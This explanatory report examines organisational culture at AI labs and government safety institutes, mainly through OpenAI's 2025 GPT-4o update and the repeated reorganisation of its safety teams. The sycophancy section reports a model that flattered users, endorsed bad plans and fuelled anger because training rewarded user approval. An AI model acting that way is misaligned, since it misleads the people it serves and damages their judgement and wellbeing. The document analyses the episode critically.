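# Organisational culture and change in AI labs and government AI safety institutions

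## How organisations change, and what makes change hard

Organisational culture is the shared assumptions and habits that determine how people act when no rule applies. Managers and accident investigators took an interest in it long before it became a concern in artificial intelligence (AI), because two organisations with similar equipment and staff can behave quite differently. It now matters for AI because a handful of companies and government bodies build or test the most capable systems, and several of them have reorganised since 2023.

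A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Its researchers train a model using large amounts of data and computing power, testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and executives decide when to release the model and to whom. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. The British and American institutes depend heavily on the companies' cooperation. A lab gives an institute access to a model, the institute's staff test it and report what they find, and the lab decides how to respond.

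AI labs and government AI safety institutions often announce changes such as a new team, a merged department or a rewritten policy, but it is harder to establish whether anyone then behaves differently. Much of the thinking about why people so often carry on as before goes back to two American scholars, Edgar Schein, who studied companies, and James Q. Wilson, who studied government agencies.

### Schein's three levels of culture

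Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, divides culture into three levels by how easily outsiders can see them. He calls the most visible level artifacts, meaning a group's practices and products, such as its offices, dress, rituals, published lists of values and organisation charts. Few outsiders can interpret the artifacts they see. For example, a visitor who thinks informality means playing around will judge a relaxed office inefficient, however much its staff get done.

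Espoused values lie below the artifacts and are the reasons and principles people give when asked why they act as they do. Basic assumptions lie deeper still. Members take them so much for granted that they find any other way of acting inconceivable and treat anyone who questions them as foreign or mad. Schein regards these assumptions as the essence of a culture.

His account of how a value turns into an assumption matters most for reform. When sales fall at a young firm, a manager might say that the firm must advertise more. Her colleagues hear this as her opinion, but they try it and sales recover. After this has happened enough times, the group forgets that advertising was once a proposal that somebody could have argued against. So a chief executive who announces a new value has only stated an opinion, which becomes part of the culture if people act on it and see it work.

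Caution is at a disadvantage in this process because when a lab delays a release and no accident follows, nobody can tell whether the delay prevented one. A skipped test, however, looks like a success every time it causes no visible harm. This is how normalisation of deviance begins, in which people come to accept a breach of standards because nothing bad has followed from it yet. Schein allows that a group may also adopt values it cannot test, as members confirm one another's beliefs, but he adds that such consensus is not automatic.

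Stated values and practice can therefore differ for years. Schein's example is Hewlett-Packard, whose "HP Way" promised teamwork and consensus while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the documents in which twelve AI companies set out how they manage severe risks. Meta states a commitment to releasing its models responsibly, but its framework does not detail the risks its leadership has in mind or how staff will manage them, and it scored 10 per cent on leadership commitment. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture. Because the scores cover only written material, they show that Meta lacked a written practice to go with its stated value. They do not show that its staff acted against that value, and a company with a thin document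 could in principle have careful testers.

Schein's earlier article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, explains why some habits outlast their usefulness. A group will drop a habit it adopted to solve a problem when the habit visibly stops working, but it will keep one it adopted to relieve anxiety more or less for ever, because nobody willingly tests whether the old danger has gone. Schein also argued that a culture's strength depends on stable membership and on how long and intense the group's shared experience has been. Young companies with a high turnover of executives therefore have weak cultures by definition, while a strong culture can survive heavy turnover in the lower ranks if the leadership stays.

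He saw little chance of changing the culture of young companies that their founders still dominate, even where somebody had identified the need, because these companies rely on their culture to hold them together. If he was right, reformers at some frontier labs would face the same difficulty, though he offered the argument as a model that still needed testing on a large number of organisations. Howard-Grenville, Bertels and Boren (2023), writing about regulators, are more optimistic about change. They define culture as beliefs together with the actions that sustain them, and argue that skilful managers and employees can adapt it gradually by changing which actions go with a belief everyone already holds. They add that a single organisation may contain several cultures. Safety researchers and sales staff at the same lab, for example, could easily take different things for granted.

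### Wilson on tasks and constraints

In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, Wilson (1989) traced the culture of each government agency to its critical tasks, the work that its front-line staff do all day. One of his comparisons, between the Registry of Motor Vehicles in Watertown, Massachusetts, and a nearby McDonald's, shows why he distrusted the usual explanations of bad service. About twenty-five people would be queuing at the Registry before the doors opened, and a simple transaction could take 45 minutes, while McDonald's had short lines and polite workers.

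Red tape could not explain the difference, because McDonald's had far more of it. Its six-hundred-page manual specified the thickness of the french fries and the order in which to flip the hamburgers. The quality of the staff could not explain it either. The Registry's clerks were adults on better pay, and when a labour shortage led McDonald's to hire older people like them, the new workers behaved just like the teenagers they replaced. The Registry was also not overstaffed, since it had lost about a quarter of its workforce in 1981 while its workload rose.

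Wilson attributed the difference to three constraints on public agencies. They cannot share out what they save or earn among their members; they cannot hire, fire, buy and build as their managers see fit; and they must serve goals that outsiders set. He asks the reader to imagine taking over the Watertown office. Better service costs money now, and no legislator gains much from shorter queues. The new manager cannot replace a surly clerk at will. If service improves, drivers will come over from the Boston office and the queue will grow back. Drivers cannot get a licence from anyone else, so the manager only has to keep complaints down. Such a manager gives the constraints priority over the official goal.

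Front-line staff, whom Wilson called operators, are in a similar position. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* lists what shapes their tasks in his account: peer expectations, earlier training, the demands of the situation, ideology, incentives, pressure from interest groups, and culture. The list does not include the official goal, which affects operators only through these other factors and is often too vague to guide their daily work. Managers can control the work only to the extent that they can observe it or measure its results. Both are difficult with police patrols, so managers have little control over them.

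Where nobody can measure results, superiors tend to judge procedure instead. *Wilson on Bureaucracy* (2013), a blog review, quotes Wilson as saying that police chiefs rarely lose their jobs because crime went up, but easily lose them when someone persuasively accuses the department of beating a prisoner or ignoring a call. An AI safety institute seems to face the same pressure. Its director can count tests and reports but not the disasters that didn't happen, and a public quarrel with a lab or a minister may well damage a career more than a test that missed something.

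People at different levels of an organisation also see it differently. Donald Kettl, summarising Wilson in The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), describes operators focused on the work, executives focused on protecting the agency's budget and independence, and managers between them who absorb the shocks. When the managers fail to pass information between the other two groups, problems get missed even though everyone has done their own job sensibly.

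Wilson's constraints bind the institutes much more than the labs. A lab can keep its earnings, pay people in shares, dismiss them quickly and choose its own goals. On his reasoning, a lab should be able to change faster than an institute, and revenue will strongly influence the direction of that change. Wilson still thought agencies could succeed. His book opens with an army, a prison system and a set of city schools that did dramatically better under the right leadership and organisation, as The American Interest's *James Q. Wilson, 1931–2012* (2012) recalls. Law & Liberty's *Bureaucracy and Some Bureaucracy Problems* objects that he emphasised the limits of agencies and neglected their power. It argues that American security and financial agencies made effective use of the broad powers they gained after the attacks of 2001 and the crash of 2008. It also gives an example from outside any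 emergency, in which Justice Department lawyers investigated city police departments, threatened to sue and obtained overhauls of police policy and training. The objection has force, but these agencies had formal powers, and a safety institute usually has no power to regulate.

### Structure, rules and conduct

When an organisation says it has changed, it may mean its structure, its rules or its conduct. Structure is who belongs to which team, what the teams are called and who reports to whom. Rules are the written policies, including the release criteria a model must meet before the company ships it. Conduct is what people do under pressure, such as when test results look odd shortly before a launch.

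Structure and rules are easy to change, because a few executives can decide on a change and announce it the same day. In Schein's model of culture, an organisation chart is an artifact, and redrawing it leaves the underlying assumptions unchanged.

Organisations can change their titles, charts or policies without changing daily conduct, which scholars call reform in name only. Suppose a lab moves its safety testers out of the product division and has their head report to the chief executive. The testers still get the model nine days before launch, the product team still earns its bonuses by launching, and everyone still believes that a rival will ship first if they wait. A tester who finds something worrying on the eighth day has the same task as before the move and stands to lose just as much by speaking up.

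In a study of the FBI and the federal drug enforcement agency, Wilson held that leaders could not simply redefine an agency's work from above (quoted by John DiIulio in *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*, The Regulatory Review, 2012). That is too strong as a general rule. If a lab gave its testers six weeks with a model and the power to stop its launch, the new structure would change their task, and probably their conduct. In a formal model by the economists Besley and Persson (*Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*), who gets to make which decisions affects which culture spreads among the staff, and the prevailing culture affects whether it is worthwhile to let them decide. Organisations in identical circumstances can settle into different lasting cultures in this model, so a lab that copied a rival's organisation chart might get quite different behaviour from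 it.

Rules raise the same difficulty. Workers follow the McDonald's manual because supervisors can watch them cook and the firm earns more when service is fast. A release criterion has no such support unless somebody checks that it is met when meeting it requires a sacrifice.

### Terms for comparing reforms

Safety culture is the part of organisational culture that governs how people notice, report and act on danger. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, follows the sociologist Susan Silbey in warning that managers cannot install it like an operating system. A safety culture makes certain acts legitimate, so that a junior pilot can overrule a senior one when safety demands it. Safety engineers rank organisations on a scale from "pathological", where people deny problems and blame one another, to "generative". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)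 accordingly asks auditors of AI companies to go beyond checking that safety policies exist and find out whether staff look for hidden weaknesses before an incident exposes them.

User orientation means organising work around what the people who use its results need, which can easily differ from what they click on or approve of. McDonald's earns more when customers leave happy, but their happiness doesn't show that the meal was good for them. It can also be unclear who the user is. A safety institute's user might be a minister, another department, the lab whose model it tests, or the public.

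Incentives are what people gain or lose by acting in a given way, including pay, shares, promotion, standing and the risk of dismissal. Wilson and Peter Clark distinguished material rewards from "solidary" ones, which are the status and company that come with belonging to a group, and "purposive" ones, which are the satisfaction of serving a goal one thinks important. Purposive incentives can be strong. For example, DiIulio described retired federal prison officials who flew at their own expense to help manage a prison riot. Frontier labs offer all three kinds, so it is hard for outsiders to tell why someone stayed quiet or left.

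Institutional memory is knowledge of past decisions, and the reasons for them, that an organisation can still use after the people involved have left. Without it, an organisation may keep a practice but forget why it was adopted. New managers may then find a slow, irritating check in the release process, and nobody can tell them whether it is obsolete or was added after a near miss.

An organisation loses money, working time, staff and knowledge when it reorganises. These losses are immediate, while the benefits come later and are uncertain, a problem the Watertown manager also faced with the legislature. Schein thought that managed change in a mature organisation would always be painful and might be impossible without replacing large numbers of people, who take their knowledge with them. Researchers have measured some of these losses in governments, but labs seldom publish theirs.

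### What to ask, and what the record can answer

Anyone comparing reforms at different organisations needs to put the same questions to each:

- What set the change off: an accident, a rival's product, a new leader, a threat from a legislature?
- Whom did the organisation treat as its user?
- Who gained or lost pay, standing or power?
- What knowledge left with the people who went?
- What did the change cost?
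- Did conduct change afterwards, in a case where the old conduct would have been easier?

The last question matters most and has the worst evidence. Schein recommended studying a culture through how it trains newcomers, how it responded to past crises, what its founders and leaders believe, and long joint inquiry with insiders. He thought the joint inquiry was necessary to uncover the culture's underlying assumptions, but outsiders can seldom do it at an AI company. They can reconstruct crises, but otherwise rely mostly on company statements, leaks and former employees. Company statements show the espoused values. Leaked documents are often genuine, but somebody chose which ones to leak. Former employees know what the work was like, but usually only in one part of the company and only until they left, and some left because they had lost an argument.

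The public knows far more about OpenAI's internal disputes than about those at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so a count of known failures would rank OpenAI worst whether or not its conduct was worse.

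## OpenAI's flattering model update of 2025: when user approval guides a release

Outsiders can follow one of OpenAI's release decisions almost day by day, because its staff have often talked to reporters and the company explained itself at length. On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), mentions a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for flattery or excessive agreement with the user.

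OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a much longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had called the first account "relatively thin". Willison (2025) compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service has failed.

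### How users' ratings entered training

ChatGPT's users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under each answer. Those clicks could change the model's character through the way OpenAI updates it. Engineers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals". Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

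The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

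To see how this can happen, suppose someone asks a chatbot to judge a plan for a café whose rent exceeds its likely takings. An accurate answer points out the problem with the rent. A flattering answer calls the plan bold and offers to help with the menu. The main signal, which covers accuracy and helpfulness, scores the accurate answer slightly higher, but users much prefer the flattering one. The total score is a weighted average of the main signal and user approval.

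| Answer (invented figures) | Main signal | User approval | Total with 10% weight on approval | Total with 25% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.725 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer wins once approval carries more than 20 per cent of the weight. In general, if the accurate answer leads by *d* on the main signal and trails by *g* on approval, the flattering one wins when the weight on approval exceeds *d*/(*d* + *g*). Two teams could each add 12 percentage points to that weight and see no harm in separate tests, but merging their work would change the ranking. The threshold also falls when the main signal distinguishes the answers less well. If the accurate answer leads by 0.02 instead of 0.10 on that signal, which is plausible for personal advice that nobody can mark as right or wrong, a weight of 5 per cent is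 enough.

OpenAI did not give the actual weights in either account, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company who examined the update concluded more firmly that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

### Why the release went ahead

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The company then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups within a small share of users and comparing the results. One candidate, known internally as HH, did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

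The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers, and usage. Training had just rewarded the model for getting thumbs-up clicks, so a flattering version was very likely to pass. Results also looked good in the offline tests, which staff run on fixed sets of questions before any user sees a model, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

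That gap is hard to excuse because the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy. Fortune quoted its statement that the assistant exists to help users, not flatter them. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had made their work part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, not ordinary people who enjoyed bad advice.

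Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff chat with the new model at length, which they call a "vibe check", and some told colleagues that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. The employees who talked to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a clearer warning. They said the Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but in that case the review failed to collect what the company's own experts knew.

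OpenAI wrote that it launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried the model, and it admitted that this "was the wrong call". Whoever made the decision had figures from users in favour of launching and an impression from testers against it. OpenAI did not say who that was. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but that does not establish that he overruled the testers himself.

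By Sunday the complaints were clear enough that OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. Starting on Monday, it spent about 24 hours restoring an earlier version, the late-March update known as GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but it was still sycophantic, though less so than the version it replaced. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly called the last couple of updates too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

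### What flattering answers do to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people take notice of bad advice that they enjoy. The researchers first put thousands of personal questions to 11 models from several companies and counted how often the answers explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than human advisers. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

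The fault was therefore not unique to OpenAI, and it existed before April. In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then measured the effects of flattery. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which outsiders had sided against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with either a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight rounds. Those given the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those given the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where people who read the endorsing reply rated themselves 62 and 43 per cent more in the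 right and were 28 and 21 per cent less willing to make amends.

Participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality across the experiments. In the live chats, they trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it objective or fair. Users who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion will press thumbs-up in good faith, so a company cannot detect the flattery by counting those clicks.

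Cheng and colleagues also found that neither a warm, chatty style nor telling people that a human had written the reply significantly changed how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The endorsement itself affected both. OpenAI's testers who worried about tone may have been noticing the less harmful part of the problem.

In the experiments, the "non-sycophantic" chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so part of the measured gap may come from criticism rather than flattery. The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The researchers measured people's intentions just after one conversation, and nobody knows how many of the quarrels stayed unresolved. The finding about preference is more reliable and is directly relevant to OpenAI's trial, where HH looked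 best partly because of users' willingness to return.

### Usage as a target

In early 2023, Turley's team at OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track use by the hour, day, week and month. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at a company that had valued impressive research demonstrations. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success.

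*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, traces the training method further back. GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to a technique known inside OpenAI as "local user preference optimization", which used people's choices between pairs of ChatGPT answers. Early versions trained this way showed little improvement in science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Daily-user figures appeared on internal dashboards, and managers praised them at staff meetings. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. In Schein's terms, repeated success was turning the method into a basic assumption.

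The pressure grew after the April episode. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less agreeable model, and in October Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo and put other projects on hold to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) also reported the memo. According to the Journal report, he asked for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should, for example, be at the top of LM Arena. The company still missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

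OpenAI denies that it puts engagement first. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company wants users to thrive, and that it tracks whether they return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The company also said it had adjusted its training so that feedback would not carry too much weight again.

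Wong has a point, since people do abandon useless products, but they may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them. A count of daily users does not show which reason brought them back. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use a chatbot more, but it is a reason not to treat more use as a sign of benefit.

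The most serious harm is the hardest to attribute to the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalised and three died. Some of those conversations began before the April update, so it cannot account for all the cases. OpenAI and others consider it unsettled how far chatbots cause such crises and how far the illness would have developed anyway.

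### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its second account OpenAI announced these changes to how it releases models:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, could now block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Spot checks by experienced staff would count for more in the final decision.
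- Some models would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- Staff would improve the offline tests and A/B trials, and check more closely whether models followed the Model Spec.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise about announcements is the easiest to check, because OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* are public. In the original entry for 25 April 2025, OpenAI presented the update as an improvement to memory and problem-solving in science and mathematics. It has since announced small changes of tone, including several in the first half of 2026. It listed known limitations in two entries from June 2025, for a voice feature and a model called o3-pro, but most later entries list none. For instance, the entry of 28 May 2026 describes GPT-5.5 Instant as easier to read and more natural, and mentions no drawbacks.

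On 10 January 2026, after observing that users preferred faster responses, OpenAI shortened one model's reasoning time on two settings and accidentally shortened it on a third. The notes have no separate entry for that change. OpenAI described it on 4 February, when it corrected the mistake.

OpenAI did improve its chatbot's behaviour. GPT-5 was less likely to validate delusions, and an independent team from Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI extended the Model Spec to cover signs of delusion and mania and to discourage emotional reliance on the chatbot.

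The promise to let testers' judgement stop a launch matters most, and public evidence on it is poor. Release notes list what a company shipped, so they would not show a launch that testers prevented. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The monitoring detected the problem only after users had the model. In March 2026 the company revised GPT-5.3 Instant, 13 days after its release, to cut down on teasing phrases that resemble clickbait, such as "You'll never believe…". These had evidently passed whatever checks were in place.

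In December 2025, during the code red, OpenAI executives overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2, according to the Journal report. The report does not say that these employees had found sycophancy or any danger, so it does not show that OpenAI broke its promise. It does show that executives could still overrule a request for delay seven months after OpenAI had undertaken to give such judgements more weight.

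### Approval and need

When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. The company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it on 13 February 2026, "likely for good", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Business customers could keep it in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by noting that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates users' attachment to GPT-4o, because most don't pay and so could not choose it.

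Some of the protesters had reasons other than wanting praise. Some told OpenAI that they needed time to move creative work to another model. Others liked GPT-4o's warmth, and a company that overrides such wishes for users' own good can be wrong about what is good for them. OpenAI responded by making later models warmer and letting people choose a personality. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer some support for this, since a friendly tone did not by itself distort participants' judgement. A chatbot could be kind to the café owner and still mention the rent. However, a single conversation cannot show whether a warm chatbot makes people dependent over months.

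Letting people choose works less well for endorsement, because they often can't tell that they are getting it. A thumbs-up records how an answer felt within moments of reading it. Whether the answer met a need depends on what happens later, when the café opens or the quarrel ends, and OpenAI's release tests didn't measure that. The British government's "user needs" method at least starts with the right question, which is what people are trying to get done. OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is better than counting clicks, but people can stay satisfied for years with an answer that didn't meet their needs, as when someone never apologises after a quarrel and remains sure he was right.

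## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026: repeated reorganisation

By the GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI had closed two teams that worked on the dangers of more advanced AI. It closed another in early 2026, and that July it put its remaining safety staff under an executive who also helps run its research. Many members of the closed teams stayed at OpenAI, and some may have continued similar work, so the closures alone do not prove that the company did less for safety. But they broke up groups that had a leader, a purpose and shared knowledge of what they had tried.

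Much of the teams' work concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system as capable as any person, which OpenAI aims to build.

| Team | Purpose | Leaders | Lifespan | Where its people went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders left; about 25 others moved to other posts, mainly in research |
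| AGI Readiness | Advise on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Miles Brundage | To October 2024 | Brundage left; economic research went to the chief economist, the rest to other departments |
| Mission Alignment | Promote the company's mission | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to about February 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams; Achiam became "chief futurist" and left in July 2026 |
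| Preparedness | Measure and limit catastrophic risks | Aleksander Mądry, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela; a new head in 2026 | From October 2023; the Financial Times reports that it closed in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on each risk |

### Superalignment and its share of computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team with four years to work out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Leike, who had run the company's earlier team for alignment research (finding ways to make AI systems do what people intend). Most of the earlier team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

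OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that half a dozen people who knew the team's work all said it never received anything close to that. The company reassessed the team's budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, but executives routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation puts the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

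Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the 20 per cent was to be scheduled and measured. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The New Yorker's figure would fit the last of these. In a paper for the British government's AI safety summit, OpenAI defined the base as the computing power it had secured by June 2023. If its capacity then grew fivefold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 4 per cent of the new total. Without a schedule, the pledge would be hard to break before its last year, and OpenAI closed the team after ten months. The refusals are better evidence of the team's standing than any percentage, because each one stopped or slowed work that its researchers wanted to do.

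The team's position worsened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the staff rebelled and he returned as chief executive. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that computing power became harder to get afterwards. Without Sutskever, the team had no member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the trouble began when the team was formed. In December the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

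Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In their reply, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave more weight to testing models under development than to theoretical work on future ones. That strategy is defensible and would explain a small budget for Superalignment, but not why OpenAI had announced a large one.

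Other safety staff were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted the leadership, told Fortune (2024) in August that he estimated only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Fortune (2024) had noted in May that many of OpenAI's new hires had backgrounds in product, sales and marketing. Schein thought that a strong culture needed stable membership, and OpenAI was losing people who held its older assumptions and hiring others who had never shared them.

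### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Few of those who left OpenAI criticised it in public, possibly because of a separation agreement that the news site Vox revealed in May 2024. According to Kahn, people who resigned had to sign the agreement, which contained a non-disparagement clause. OpenAI pays employees partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs, as they continue to work there. If former employees criticised OpenAI in public, or even acknowledged that the clause existed, the company could take back their vested equity. OpenAI told employees that they would also lose it if they refused to sign.

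Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones because they have no job to lose. The agreements removed that advantage by putting their past earnings at risk. While the clause was secret, the agreements also misled outsiders, who could not tell whether former employees were silent out of contentment or fear.

Altman said he had not known of the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it was correcting its exit paperwork, and that worried former employees could contact him. Later that month the company wrote to former employees, confirming that they would keep their vested equity and releasing them from the clause, except where it bound both sides. The clause could still have kept former employees silent without being enforced, because OpenAI would have had no reason to act against anyone who complied.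 Some of Kahn's sources on the computing budget insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their equity.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body;
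- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

An OpenAI spokeswoman agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and the company set up an anonymous hotline for employees, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. An internal hotline meets only part of the signatories' request, because they also wanted to reach people outside the company.

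### AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and the mission statement

Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving, according to the newsletter Obsolete. OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, took over his team's economic research, but Brundage did not specify where its other staff would go, Fortune (2024) reported. It is less clear who took over advising OpenAI on whether it was ready for AGI. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left later and told colleagues that the team's closure was part of the reason.

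A month before Brundage left, Altman had put Achiam in charge of the new Mission Alignment team, on the same day that Murati and two leading researchers announced they were leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the team had ended in 2026. The team had seven people, enough to explain the mission to colleagues but hardly enough to check whether the whole company followed it, so its closure may have had little effect on daily work.

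The official wording of that mission had also changed. OpenAI states it in its tax returns as a non-profit, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the versions:

| Tax year | What the mission statement contained |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans and capabilities openly |
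| 2018–2019 | The same without the sentence on openness |
| 2020 | Small changes of wording |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity; "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | As in 2021, but with AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The 2024 version, which became public in November 2025, leaves out both safety and the freedom from any need for financial return. Gioino writes that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but on her own list it first appears in 2022. Earlier filings used "safe AI".

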